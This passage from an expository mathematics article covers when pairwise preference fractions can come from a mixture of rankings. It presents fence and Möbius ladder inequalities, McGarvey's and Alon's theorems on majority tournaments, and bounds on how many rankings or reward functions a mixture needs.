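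Totschnig and colleagues consider voters who may be indifferent between some options and can then answer either way. They measure a voter's indecision by its *width*, the size of the largest group of options among which the voter has no preferences. A voter with a complete ranking has width 1. If every voter may have width n, any pattern is possible, because nobody needs to have any preferences. The six-option pattern requires only width 2. To produce it, half of the crowd ranks the v's in the order v₁, v₂, v₃ and the u's in the order u₁, u₂, u₃, and the other half reverses both orders. No voter has a preference between any v and any u, so the voters can give whatever answers the pattern requires for those pairs.

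This is a case of a general result in their paper. For patterns made of 0, ½ and 1, width k is enough whenever we can sort the options into k groups with no unanimous pair inside any group. Finding the smallest width that works is NP-complete, however, even for patterns made of only 0 and 1. (NP-complete problems are ones for which no fast general method is known.)

### Fence inequalities

The counterexample relies on unanimous preferences, which real data seldom contain. We can get a condition that applies to any pattern by counting how many of nine preferences can hold in a single ranking. Three of them place each u above the v with the same number, and the other six place each v above the two u's with different numbers.

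Suppose that a ranking puts u above v for m of the three numbers. Any two of those numbers form a loop like the one above, so the ranking must give up at least one of the two "v above u" preferences in that loop. Different loops use different preferences, so the losses add up:

| Numbers with u above v | "v above u" preferences kept, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
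| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

No ranking holds more than seven of the nine, and so no average of rankings does either. This is the *3-fence inequality*:

p(u₁,v₁) + p(u₂,v₂) + p(u₃,v₃) + (the six fractions p(vⱼ,uᵢ) with i ≠ j) ≤ 7.

In the counterexample, the left side is 1.5 + 6 = 7.5. If only a share q of the crowd prefers each v to the u's with different numbers, the left side is 1.5 + 6q, which still exceeds 7 when q is above 11/12, or about 92%. At exactly 11/12, a mixture exists. Half of its weight goes to rankings such as v₂, v₃, u₁, v₁, u₂, u₃, where one u is above the v with the same number, and half to rankings such as v₃, u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂, u₃, where two are. Spreading each half evenly over all renumberings of the options makes the other fractions equal ½.

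The argument works for any number k of u's and v's. Holding m of the "u above v" preferences costs at least m(m − 1)/2 of the others, and m − m(m − 1)/2 is never more than 1. The total is therefore at most k(k − 1) + 1, which gives the *k-fence inequality*:

(sum of the k fractions p(uᵢ,vᵢ)) + (sum of the k(k − 1) fractions p(vⱼ,uᵢ) with i ≠ j) ≤ k² − k + 1.

Replacing each p(vⱼ,uᵢ) by 1 − p(uᵢ,vⱼ) gives a shorter form:

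(sum of p(uᵢ,vᵢ)) − (sum of p(uᵢ,vⱼ) with i ≠ j) ≤ 1.

Doignon and Rexhep note that, for every k from 3 up, this inequality defines a facet of the linear ordering polytope over 2k or more options. These facets, called fences, are the family mentioned earlier that psychologists and operations researchers both discovered.

Larger fences rule out patterns that smaller ones allow. Suppose there are four u's and four v's, each numbered 1 to 4. Everybody prefers each v to the u's with different numbers, one third of the crowd prefers each u to the v with the same number, and all other pairs split evenly. Any three of these one-third fractions sum to 1, which a 3-fence allows, but all four sum to 4/3, which exceeds the 4-fence's limit of 1.

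Yet if we remove any one option from this pattern, the rest is realizable. If we remove u₄, for example, we can divide the crowd into thirds, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The members of third i place uᵢ directly above vᵢ, with the other v's above this pair and the other u's below it. Each third then supplies one of the three remaining fractions of ⅓, and its members can vary the order within the upper and lower blocks to produce the even splits. The same construction, with fractions of 1/(k − 1), gives an unrealizable pattern over 2k options that becomes realizable when restricted to any smaller set of those options. Therefore, no test that looks only at a fixed number of options at a time can be complete, however large that number is.

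### Möbius ladders and other families

We can also derive the 3-fence inequality by counting loops. Its nine preferences contain three loops of four options, one for each pair of the three numbers. A ranking must reject at least one preference in each loop. No preference belongs to all three loops, so a ranking must reject at least two of the nine.

A *Möbius ladder inequality* extends this to any odd number k of loops, arranged in a ring so that each loop shares a preference with each of its two neighbors. Since rejecting one preference can break at most two loops, a ranking must reject at least (k + 1)/2 preferences to break all k loops. If the loops contain N different preferences, the corresponding fractions sum to at most N − (k + 1)/2.

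The name comes from drawing the loops as squares in a strip, where neighbouring squares share an edge like a rung of a ladder. If the arrows in every square form a loop, the shared edges must alternate in direction along the strip. With an odd number of squares, the arrows at the two ends match only if we give the strip a half twist before joining them, which makes a Möbius band.

Doignon and Rexhep illustrate the family with 14 options and 21 preferences, which form seven loops of four. A ranking must reject at least four of the preferences, so the 21 fractions sum to at most 17. This excludes, for example, a pattern in which seven people sit at a round table and each has two of the options, u and v. Everybody in the crowd prefers each person's v to the u's of both neighbours, and the crowd splits evenly on all other pairs. By the argument from the counterexample, no ranking in the mixture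 can put u above v for both of two neighbours, so each ranking does so for at most three of the seven people. The even splits require an average of 3.5.

The table and the fences are both instances of a more general construction. Draw a graph with one dot for each u and v that share a number, and join two dots with a line if the inequality is to include the preferences for each one's v over the other's u. The *graphical inequality* of the graph is

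(sum of p(uᵢ,vᵢ) over the dots) − (sum of p(uᵢ,vⱼ) + p(uⱼ,vᵢ) over the lines) ≤ β,

where β is the largest value that (number of dots − number of lines between them) takes for any selection of dots. A triangle gives the 3-fence, a graph with all its dots joined to one another gives a larger fence, and a ring of seven gives the Möbius ladder above.

Koppen proved in 1995 that a graph gives a facet only if it is connected, has more than one line, and removing any line increases the size of its largest *stable set*, a set of dots with no lines between them. A ring of seven dots qualifies because its largest stable set has three dots, and removing any line raises that to four. A ring of six fails because the largest stable set has three dots both before and after a line is removed. Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2008), in *Weighted graphs defining facets*, study a version in which some dots count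 more than others. They show that every such facet comes from shortening some of the paths in a kind of graph already known from research on stable sets.

### How many facets are there?

Researchers have used computers to find the facets for small numbers of options. The third column below counts the facets that come from the earlier conditions. There is one for each ordered pair, and these keep the fractions between 0 and 1. There are also two triangle inequalities for each triple.

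| Options | Rankings | Facets from the basic conditions | All facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 70 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 112 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 168 | 488,875,156 (conjectured) |

With up to five options, the basic conditions give every facet of the polytope. With six, they give fewer than one facet in twelve, and with seven, about one in 800. The facets also eventually outnumber the rankings, even though the number of rankings grows very quickly.

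Many facets differ only in how the options are labelled, so the 910 facets for six options fall into five classes: the range conditions (30), the triangle inequalities (40), the 3-fences (120) and two more classes with 720 facets in total. For seven options there are 27 classes.

The figures for six to eight options come from SMAPO's *Linear ordering polytope*, a page in an online library of polytope descriptions at Heidelberg University. Its list for seven options is complete, although Sprumont describes the problem as open for more than six. The list for eight may still be missing some facets. An earlier list by Christof and Reinelt had 488,602,996 facets. In December 2014, Lörwald and Reinelt's software, PANDA, added ten classes containing another 272,160.

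A short, complete list of inequalities for every n is unlikely to exist. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) explains that if the length of such a list grew only polynomially with n, a computer could efficiently solve the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard. Doignon and Rexhep point out that this does not rule out a very long list with a neat mathematical structure, but every attempt to find that structure has failed so far. Itzhak Gilboa's *A Necessary but Insufficient Condition for the Stochastic Binary Choice Problem* (1990) introduced the *diagonal inequality*, which includes Cohen and Falmagne's conditions as special cases. One counterexample shows that the diagonal inequality is insufficient, and therefore that Cohen and Falmagne's conditions are too. The same counterexample shows that a separate set of conditions due to Fishburn is also insufficient.

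### A complete criterion

A complete test exists if we don't require the inequalities to be listed in advance. It is easiest to understand as a bet against the crowd.

Suppose a bookmaker will draw one person at random from the crowd. For every ordered pair of options, the bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $1 if this person ranks the first option above the second. The ticket for a over b costs p(a,b) dollars, so it costs 70 cents when the preference for a over b is 70%. Anyone can buy or sell tickets at these prices.

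If three options form a loop of 70% majorities, a trader can sell one ticket for each step of the loop and collect $2.10. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so whoever the bookmaker draws, the trader pays out at most $2 and makes at least 10 cents. In the six-option counterexample, the trader sells the nine tickets of the 3-fence for $7.50 and pays out at most $7.

When a pattern is realizable, no such scheme exists. If the bookmaker draws from a mixture that produces the pattern, the average payout on each ticket equals its price, and this goes for any bundle of tickets too. At least one ranking in the mixture must then make the bundle pay out as much as it cost, so the trader's profit isn't certain. (Jim's advisor is a borderline case. A trader who sells the three tickets of her loop collects $2, and each of her rankings pays out exactly $2.)

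The converse also holds: if a pattern is not realizable, a certain profit is available. Such a pattern violates the inequality of at least one facet, and the coefficients in that inequality tell the trader how many of each ticket to sell. The full criterion is that a pattern is realizable exactly when, for every choice of non-negative weights c(a,b),

(sum of c(a,b) × p(a,b) over all ordered pairs) ≤ (the largest sum of c(a,b) that any one ranking gives over the pairs where it places a above b).

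The left side is what the trader collects, and the right side is the most the trader might have to pay. Negative weights, which would represent buying tickets, add no new conditions. The tickets for a over b and for b over a together cost $1 and always pay $1, so buying one has the same effect on profit as selling the other. Mathematicians call this kind of criterion *dual* because it replaces a search for a mixture with a search for weights that rule one out. The "Dutch book" arguments of probability theory use the same reasoning to show that a person whose stated probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

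Every inequality so far is this criterion with particular weights. A weight of 1 on each step of a loop of three gives a triangle inequality, and a weight of 1 on each of the nine preferences in a 3-fence gives the fence inequality. There are infinitely many weightings, but one for each facet would be enough. However, we don't know all the facets, and finding the right-hand side of the inequality for a given weighting means solving the linear ordering problem. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) note in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* that, even with the newest algorithms, testing whether choice data fit a random utility model remains NP-hard in general.

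Economists know a more general form of the criterion, the *axiom of revealed stochastic preference*, which Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter developed around 1970. It covers choices from sets of any size. The axiom applies to every finite list of choices, where each choice is a set of options and the one picked from it, and repeats are allowed and counted each time. It requires that the shares of the crowd making each choice add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking would make. When every set on the list is a pair, this is the criterion above with whole-number weights, because listing a choice three times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3. Whole numbers are enough, since every facet of the polytope has an inequality with whole-number coefficients.

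Gilboa and Monderer (1992), in *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem*, used game theory to prove another equivalence for pairwise choices. They call it an implicit characterization because it doesn't list the inequalities either. But it helped them find new explicit inequalities, including a set that generalizes both Cohen and Falmagne's conditions and Fishburn's.

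## How strong can the majorities be when many options form cycles?

A pattern records which option wins each pair and by how much. A mixture of rankings can reproduce any choice of winners, however many cycles it contains, as long as the majorities are slim enough. For most choices of winners, the majorities must get slimmer as the number of options grows.

An *arrangement of majorities* is a choice of winner for every pair of options. Graph theorists call it a *tournament*, because it looks like the results of a contest in which everybody plays everybody else once. Ten options have 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ arrangements, or about 35 trillion. Only 3.6 million of these, one for each ranking, have no cycles.

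### McGarvey's theorem

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce every arrangement, even though each voter has a consistent ranking. The proof needs only one device, a couple of rankings that agree about a single pair. For five options, the couple for a over b is

a, b, c, d, e

e, d, c, a, b

Both rankings put a above b. They disagree about every other pair, because c, d and e are below a and b in one ranking and above them in the other, and the order of c, d and e is also reversed. If each ranking has a weight of ½, then p(a,b) is 1 and every other fraction is ½.

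Now take one such couple for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, with the desired winner in the place of a, and give all the rankings equal weight. Each preference fraction is then the average of a single 1 and many halves, which comes to

1/2 + 1/(n(n−1)).

Every desired winner therefore has a majority. The majorities are 2/3 with three options, which is the most a loop of three allows. They fall to 58.3% with four options and 51.1% with ten.

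The couples can also have unequal weights, and this gives a simple test. Suppose that we want p(a,b) to be at a distance d from ½. The couple for the winner of that pair moves the fraction by ½ when it has all the weight, so it needs a weight of 2d. The weights for all the pairs must add up to no more than 1. Any weight left over can go to a ranking and its reverse, which together leave every fraction at ½. A pattern is therefore realizable whenever

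(sum over all pairs of the distance between the fraction and ½) ≤ ½.

In particular, a mixture of rankings can always reproduce the majorities if every pair's distance is at most 1/(n(n−1)). The test is sufficient but not necessary. A crowd that unanimously holds one ranking has a distance of ½ on every pair and fails the test by a wide margin, even though that single ranking reproduces its preferences. For a majority cycle of three options, the test is exact because the triangle inequality also limits the sum of the three distances to ½.

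Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, uses the same averaging step to answer a question from the mathematician Gil Kalai about crowds whose members have cyclic preferences of their own. Suppose everyone's preferences form the same arrangement apart from the labels, and every relabelling is allowed. Such a crowd can produce every arrangement of majorities unless each option in the individual arrangement beats exactly half of the others. Rankings can therefore produce every arrangement, because the top option beats all the others. In a loop of three options, each option beats exactly one of the other two, and a crowd of people who each prefer in a loop can only produce a majority loop or ties.

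Independent utilities can also produce every arrangement. In *Dominating sets in k-majority tournaments*, Alon, Brightwell and colleagues (2006) turn k rankings into dice by giving each option a die with k faces. The numbers on the first faces follow the first ranking, the numbers on the second faces are all larger and follow the second ranking, and so on. If a is above b in t of the rankings, its die wins t of the k comparisons between matching faces and exactly half of the rest. A majority in the rankings therefore remains a majority for the dice, but its distance from ½ shrinks by a factor of k. For example, the majorities of 2/3 among Condorcet's three voters become 5/9 for the dice, as in the Moon and Moser set above.

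### Alon's theorem

McGarvey's couples are wasteful, since each of them helps only one pair. A ranking that agrees with somewhat more than half of the desired majorities would help many pairs at once. Alon, in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* (2002), used such rankings to show that every arrangement is possible with majorities of at least

1/2 + c/√n,

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n. Alon's proof works with c = 1/16 and makes no attempt to find the best value.

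| Options | McGarvey's majorities | Alon's guarantee with c = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.3% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| 100 | 50.01% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.0001% | 50.2% |

The proof starts with a single ranking. Attach a non-negative weight to each desired majority, and let W be the total. A random ranking agrees with each majority half of the time, so on average it agrees with a weight of W/2. Alon shows that some ranking always agrees with at least

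(1/2 + 1/(16√n)) × W.

To find such a ranking, we look for two separate groups of options, Z and C, such that the preferences for members of Z over members of C outweigh the opposite preferences by a surplus of at least W/(8√n). We put Z above C and order the options within each group at random. The remaining options, also in random order, go either all above or all below the two groups, with equal probability. Each majority that isn't between Z and C then contributes half of its weight on average. The majorities between Z and C contribute half of their total weight plus half of the surplus, and half of the surplus is at least W/(16√n). At least one ranking produced this way must do at least as well as the average.

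Such groups always exist:

1. Split the options at random into A and B. This separates each pair half of the time, so some split has at least W/2 of the weight between A and B. Let B be the smaller side, with at most n/2 options.
2. Split B at random into X and Y. For each option a in A, add up the net weight in favour of X over a and subtract the net weight in favour of Y over a. Each member of B contributes one term to this sum, with a random sign. Random signs seldom cancel completely: a sum of m ones with random signs is typically about √m away from zero. An inequality due to Stanisław Szarek, together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, shows that the average size of the sum is at least the weight between a and B divided by √n. Over all of A, this comes to at least W/(2√n), so some split achieves that much.
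3. At least half of this, W/(4√n), comes from X alone or from Y alone. Keep that part of B. On balance, the weights favour it over some members of A and favour other members of A over it. Keep the members of A on whichever of these two sides has the larger total, which is at least W/(8√n). The favoured group is Z, and the other is C.

Joel Spencer had already proved a version for equal weights around 1971. Alon needed arbitrary weights for the next step, which turns single rankings into a mixture.

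Imagine a game in which one player picks a pair of options and the other picks a ranking. The second player wins if the ranking puts the pair's desired winner above the other option. Whatever probabilities the first player assigns to the pairs, we can treat them as weights, so some ranking wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n). By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can randomize over rankings so as to guarantee the same chance without knowing the first player's plan. This random choice is a mixture, and the guarantee holds for every pair, so each desired winner has a preference fraction of at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n).

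### Why most arrangements allow no more

A mixture can give every desired winner a large majority only if some single ranking agrees with a large share of the desired pairwise results. If every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, the rankings in the mixture agree on average with at least a 1/2 + δ share of the n(n−1)/2 results, so at least one ranking agrees with at least that share.

If a coin toss decides the majority for each pair, no such ranking exists once δ is much larger than 1/√n. Write N for the number of pairs. The number of majorities that a fixed ranking agrees with behaves like the number of heads in N tosses, so the chance that it exceeds N/2 by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/N). When t is a little above ½ n^(3/2) √(ln n), this chance is still small after multiplying by n!, the number of rankings, so it is unlikely that any ranking does this well. Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega removed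 the logarithm in 1983 by showing that, for some constant b, the probability that no ranking agrees with more than N/2 + b n^(3/2) of the majorities tends to 1. Since N is about n²/2, this limits δ to about 2b/√n.

Alon's guarantee therefore has the right order of magnitude, and for almost all arrangements the largest possible majorities shrink towards ½ at the rate of 1/√n. Arrangements that allow some fixed majority, such as 51%, become extremely rare as n grows. Alon shows that there are at most 2^(cn(log n)²) of them, for some constant c, out of 2^(n(n−1)/2) arrangements in total.

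For a specific example, which the coin tosses don't give, Alon uses arrangements built from square numbers, known as *Paley tournaments*. The options are the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Option i beats option j if i − j has the same remainder as a nonzero square when divided by p. With seven options, the squares leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4, so option 6 beats 5, 4 and 2. Alon reports that no ranking can agree with more than a share 1/2 + O(log p/√p) of the majorities, and asks for an explicit example without the logarithm.

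In *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) computed the exact limits for Paley tournaments with up to 47 options. These tournaments are so symmetrical that relabelling the options can carry any majority to any other without changing the tournament. We can therefore take a ranking that agrees with as many majorities as possible and spread the weight evenly over all its copies under these relabellings. Every majority then has the same size, equal to the share of majorities that the original ranking agrees with, and no mixture can make them all larger.

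| Options | Majorities | Most that one ranking agrees with | Largest possible majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 66.7% |
| 11 | 55 | 35 | 63.6% |
| 19 | 171 | 107 | 62.6% |
| 23 | 253 | 161 | 63.6% |
| 27 | 351 | 216 | 61.5% |
| 43 | 903 | 543 | 60.1% |
| 47 | 1,081 | 658 | 60.9% |

The version with 27 options uses finite field arithmetic instead of remainders. The limit falls slowly and unevenly. With 43 options, Alon's guarantee is only 51.0%, so c = 1/16 is much smaller than it needs to be for arrangements of this size.

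### The realizable region around ½

Alon's theorem guarantees only a minimum size for the majorities, but a pattern specifies exact fractions. The bookmaker's criterion from the previous section extends the result to exact fractions and shows that a pattern is realizable whenever every fraction is within 1/(16√n) of ½.

Suppose a trader sells any bundle of tickets at the prices in such a pattern. Opposite tickets for the same pair cancel out, so we can assume the bundle contains tickets for at most one direction of each pair. If it holds W tickets, the trader collects at most (1/2 + 1/(16√n)) × W dollars. By Alon's result about single rankings, the bundle pays out at least that much under some ranking. No bundle therefore guarantees the trader a profit, so some mixture of rankings reproduces the pattern.

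With 100 options, every fraction can take any value from 49.4% to 50.6%, independently of the others. McGarvey's condition doesn't cover all of these patterns, because it requires the distances from ½ to add up to at most ½, and they add up to about 31 when all 4,950 fractions are at the edge of Alon's range. But it allows one fraction to be 95% if all the others are ½, which is outside Alon's range. Averages of the two kinds of pattern are also realizable, so one fraction can be anywhere between 25% and 75% while all the others vary freely within 1/(32√n) of ½.

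The free range can't be much wider than this. If every fraction could vary by a large multiple of 1/√n, every arrangement would be possible with majorities of that size, but random arrangements show that some are not.

A wider range of fractions is guaranteed to be realizable when a survey skips most pairs. Alon notes that if each option is in at most d comparisons, √d can replace √n in the theorem, because the random sum in the proof then has at most d terms. The same ticket argument shows that any fractions within about 1/(23√d) of 1/2 are realizable. If a survey covers 1,000 options but compares each with only four others, any fractions between 47.9% and 52.1% are realizable. If it compares every pair, the guaranteed range is about 49.8% to 50.2%.

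### Loops within loops

Majorities can stay well above ½ even when many options form cycles. *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022) describes nine options in three groups of three. The options within each group form a majority loop. The groups also form a loop, in which every member of the first group beats every member of the second, every member of the second beats every member of the third, and every member of the third beats every member of the first. A mixture of rankings can make all 36 majorities 2/3.

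Their mixture first picks one of the three rotations of the groups at random, and then independently picks a rotation of the options within each group. The fractions don't depend on this independence, so three voters who use the same rotation throughout are enough. If the groups are A, B and C, the voters can rank the options as follows:

A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂, B₃, C₁, C₂, C₃

B₂, B₃, B₁, C₂, C₃, C₁, A₂, A₃, A₁

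C₃, C₁, C₂, A₃, A₁, A₂, B₃, B₁, B₂

Two of the three voters prefer A₁ to A₂, two prefer every A to every B, and so on around each loop. Almanza and colleagues note that we can repeat the nesting indefinitely. Replacing each option with a loop of three gives 27 options, then 81, and the majorities remain 2/3 at every level.

An arrangement of n options in which every option wins half of its comparisons has the most loops of three possible, n(n² − 1)/24. The nested arrangement of nine options reaches this maximum, since each option beats exactly four others. For 27 options the maximum is 819. The Paley tournament with 27 options also has 819 loops, but its majorities cannot all exceed 61.5%, because its loops overlap differently. A single ranking can agree with two of the three majorities in every loop of the nested arrangement, but no ranking can do this in the Paley tournament.

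### The smallest arrangements that rule out 2/3

No arrangement with a cycle can do better than the nested loops. If it has a cycle of more than three options, the majority between the first option and the third either gives a shorter cycle or closes a loop of three. Repeating this always leads to a loop of three, whose majorities cannot all exceed 2/3. (The loop of four 75% majorities described earlier is no exception, because its other two pairs are ties.)

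*Smallest tournaments not realizable by 2/3-majority voting* (Shepardson and Tovey, 2009) defines the *predictability* of an arrangement as the largest majority that all its pairs can reach at once. Predictability is 1 for an arrangement without cycles and at most 2/3 for any other.

With up to seven options, every arrangement with a cycle reaches 2/3. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger (2013), in *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations*, checked all 456 arrangements of seven options by computer and found three rankings that produce each one. Winning a vote among three people takes at least two of them, so the majorities are at least 2/3. One of the 456 is the Paley tournament, in which any two options both lose to some third option. Alon and colleagues had already found three rankings for it:

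6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

2, 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4

1, 4, 0, 3, 6, 2, 5

Itzhak Gilboa's 1990 paper on the diagonal inequality contained an arrangement of 54 options that rules out 2/3, and asked whether a smaller one exists. Shepardson and Tovey found one with eight options, where the limit is 13/20, or 65%, and proved that none is smaller. The obstacle consists of 20 of the 28 majorities:

| Option | Beats |
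|---|---|
| A | C, D |
| B | D, E |
| C | E, F |
| D | E, F, G |
| E | A, G, H |
| F | A, B, G |
| G | B, C, H |
| H | D, F |

We can confirm the limit by counting loops. The table contains twelve loops of three (ACE, ACF, ADE, ADF, BDF, BDG, BEG, CEG, CFG, DEH, DGH and FGH) and one loop of four (BEHF), which together use each of the 20 majorities exactly twice. A ranking must disagree with at least one majority in each of these 13 loops. Since each majority is in only two loops, the ranking must disagree with at least 6.5 majorities, which rounds up to seven. Every ranking therefore agrees with at most 13 of the 20, so the average for any mixture is also at most 13, and the 20 majorities cannot all be above 65%. Without the rounding, which was also needed for the Möbius ladders, the limit would be 13.5/20, or 67.5%, which would not rule out majorities of 2/3.

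Either option can win in each of the eight pairs missing from the table. This gives 256 arrangements, or 96 if we count those that differ only in their labels as one. Eggermont and colleagues found that these 96 are the only arrangements of eight options that three rankings cannot produce.

The exceptions then multiply quickly. The table below combines their counts with those of Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, again ignoring differences in labels:

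| Options | Arrangements | Arrangements that rule out 2/3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,829,451 | 29.1% |

Most of the exceptions with nine options contain the eight-option obstacle, but 1,054 of them don't, and these involve 40 further obstacles. The lowest limit Shepardson and Tovey found for nine options was 64/99, or about 64.6%, so the first arrangements to rule out 2/3 majorities still allow majorities close to that size. With eleven options, 58% of all arrangements can't be produced by three voters, although a larger crowd can produce some of these with 2/3 majorities.

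## How many rankings does a mixture need?

The number of rankings a mixture needs depends on how closely it has to match the pattern. With seven options, three rankings are enough to produce any arrangement of majorities, but reproducing the exact fractions almost always takes 22. With 100 options, an exact match can take 4,951 rankings, while 25 are enough to match the fractions roughly on average.

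### Matching every fraction exactly

A mixture of at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings can exactly reproduce any realizable pattern over n options, even one from a crowd with millions of different rankings. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, as stated in *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015): any point in a polytope in D dimensions is a weighted average of at most D + 1 corners. The linear ordering polytope has one dimension per pair of options, so the bound is 4 rankings for three options, 46 for ten and 4,951 for a hundred. Halpern and colleagues apply the theorem in the same way to reward functions that rank the responses to a single prompt.

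If a mixture has more than D + 1 components, we can shift weight between them without changing any preference fraction. We describe a shift by one number per component, positive if the component gains weight and negative if it loses weight. The numbers must sum to zero and leave each of the D fractions unchanged. These conditions give D + 1 linear equations with more than D + 1 unknowns, so there is a solution other than all zeros. Since its numbers sum to zero, at least one is negative. We can therefore increase the size of the shift until some component's weight first reaches zero. That ranking drops out, and the pattern stays the same. We can repeat this until at most D + 1 rankings are left.

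The first example in this article shows such a shift. One mixture for the fractions 70%, 80% and 80% had weights of 0.6 on A, B, C; 0.2 on B, A, C; 0.1 on C, A, B; and 0.1 on C, B, A. Moving 0.1 from the first ranking to the second and 0.1 from the fourth to the third removes the fourth ranking and leaves the other three with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the crowd of ten people.

Few patterns can be reproduced with fewer than D + 1 rankings. The mixtures of two given rankings fill a line segment, those of three fill at most a triangle, and those of D rankings fill a region with at most D − 1 dimensions. Such a region has no volume in D dimensions, just as a line has no area. There are only finitely many ways to choose D rankings, so all these regions together have no volume. A realizable pattern picked at random from the polytope therefore needs all D + 1 rankings with probability 1.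 Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009), in *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*, apply this dimension count to a wider class of data, including sales figures from shops where each customer buys the product they rank highest among those on offer.

With three options, the only patterns that need fewer than four rankings are those where one of the fractions is 0 or 1, a triangle inequality holds with equality, or one option does equally well against both of the others. The 70%, 80% and 80% pattern is one of these, because C loses to A and to B by the same margin. If the fraction for A over C rises from 80% to 81%, the pattern needs four rankings, and one person in a hundred has to switch from C, A, B to A, C, B.

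So a change of one percentage point can alter the number of rankings needed. Surveys seldom measure fractions that precisely, which is a good reason to consider approximate matches.

### Keeping every fraction close

Suppose we want every fraction in the mixture to be within ε of the crowd's. We can start with an exact mixture, draw k rankings from it at random according to their weights, allowing repeats, and give each draw a weight of 1/k. For each pair a and b, the new fraction is the share of draws that put a above b, as in an opinion poll with k respondents.

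Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a poll is far off. For one pair, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is off is at most the sum of their separate chances (this step is called a *union bound*):

n(n−1) × e^(−2kε²).

When this is less than 1, at least one possible sample has no pair with an error of ε or more. That happens as soon as

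k > ln(n(n−1)) / (2ε²).

Nothing here requires the errors in different pairs to be independent, and they aren't, since the same k rankings determine all of them.

| Options | Exact match | Every fraction within 5 points | Every fraction within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | about 900 | about 22,500 |
| 100 | 4,951 | about 1,840 | about 46,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,501 | about 2,760 | about 69,100 |

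The sampling bound hardly depends on the number of options, but halving the allowed error ε quadruples it. With few options, the exact bound is smaller, so the sampling bound doesn't help. The sampling bound becomes the smaller one at 58 options for errors of up to five percentage points, and at 343 options for errors of up to one point.

Farias and colleagues use the same two steps to show that a short list of customer types can predict a shop's revenue. Their version covers every selection of up to C products, and for a fixed C, the number of rankings grows with the logarithm of the number of products. A small mixture can therefore also approximate how often people would pick each option from a set of three or four, if we draw it from the crowd's actual rankings. If we know only the pairwise fractions, we might draw it from another mixture that produces the same fractions but different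 choices from larger sets.

The result is a case of the *approximate Carathéodory theorem*, which applies to polytopes in general. *Approximate Carathéodory bounds via Discrepancy Theory* (2022) gives the version for the largest error in any coordinate, in which the number of points is proportional to log(d)/ε², where d is the number of coordinates.

### Keeping the average error small

The logarithm disappears if only the average error has to be small, so that a few pairs may be far off. Halpern and colleagues average the squared difference between the two fractions across pairs. They prove that 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep this mean squared error at or below ε, however many responses or prompts there are.

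Their proof draws k annotators at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of all annotators prefers one response to another, the number who do so in the sample has a binomial distribution. The sample share is correct on average, and its expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k),

because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. Every pair has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so the average over all pairs does too. Some sample must do at least as well as expected, and setting k to at least 1/(4ε) gives the result. The average can also give more weight to some pairs than to others, for example to the responses that a chatbot produces most often.

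For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 25 reward functions. Because ε is a squared error, a typical error may be as large as its square root, 0.1, or ten percentage points. The bound also allows up to a quarter of the pairs to be off by 20 points. A typical error of five points corresponds to ε = 0.0025 and requires 100 reward functions, and a typical error of one point requires 2,500. With seven options or fewer on a single prompt, an exact match needs at most 22 rankings, which is already fewer than the 25 given for an approximate match.

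The sampled mixture is more accurate where the crowd is closer to agreement. For a 90% to 10% split, p(1 − p) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even split. A unanimous preference has no error because every ranking in the sample respects it. But a sample of 25 random rankings shows a 51% majority as a minority about 46% of the time, and it has a 78% chance of missing any given group that makes up 1% of the crowd.

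Almanza and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rankings, using root mean squared error instead. In their theorem, 4/ε² rankings with equal weights can keep both this error and the average absolute error below ε. For a typical error of ten points, this gives 400 rankings, 16 times as many as the bound from Halpern and colleagues. Their bound is larger because they choose k large enough for a random sample to meet both error limits at least half of the time, while Halpern and colleagues only need one good sample to exist.

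They also describe the result as a compact way to store a pattern. A mixture of k equally weighted rankings can be stored by listing each option's position in each of the k rankings. For 1,000 options and 100 rankings, that takes 100,000 numbers, compared with 499,500 fractions for the full pattern.

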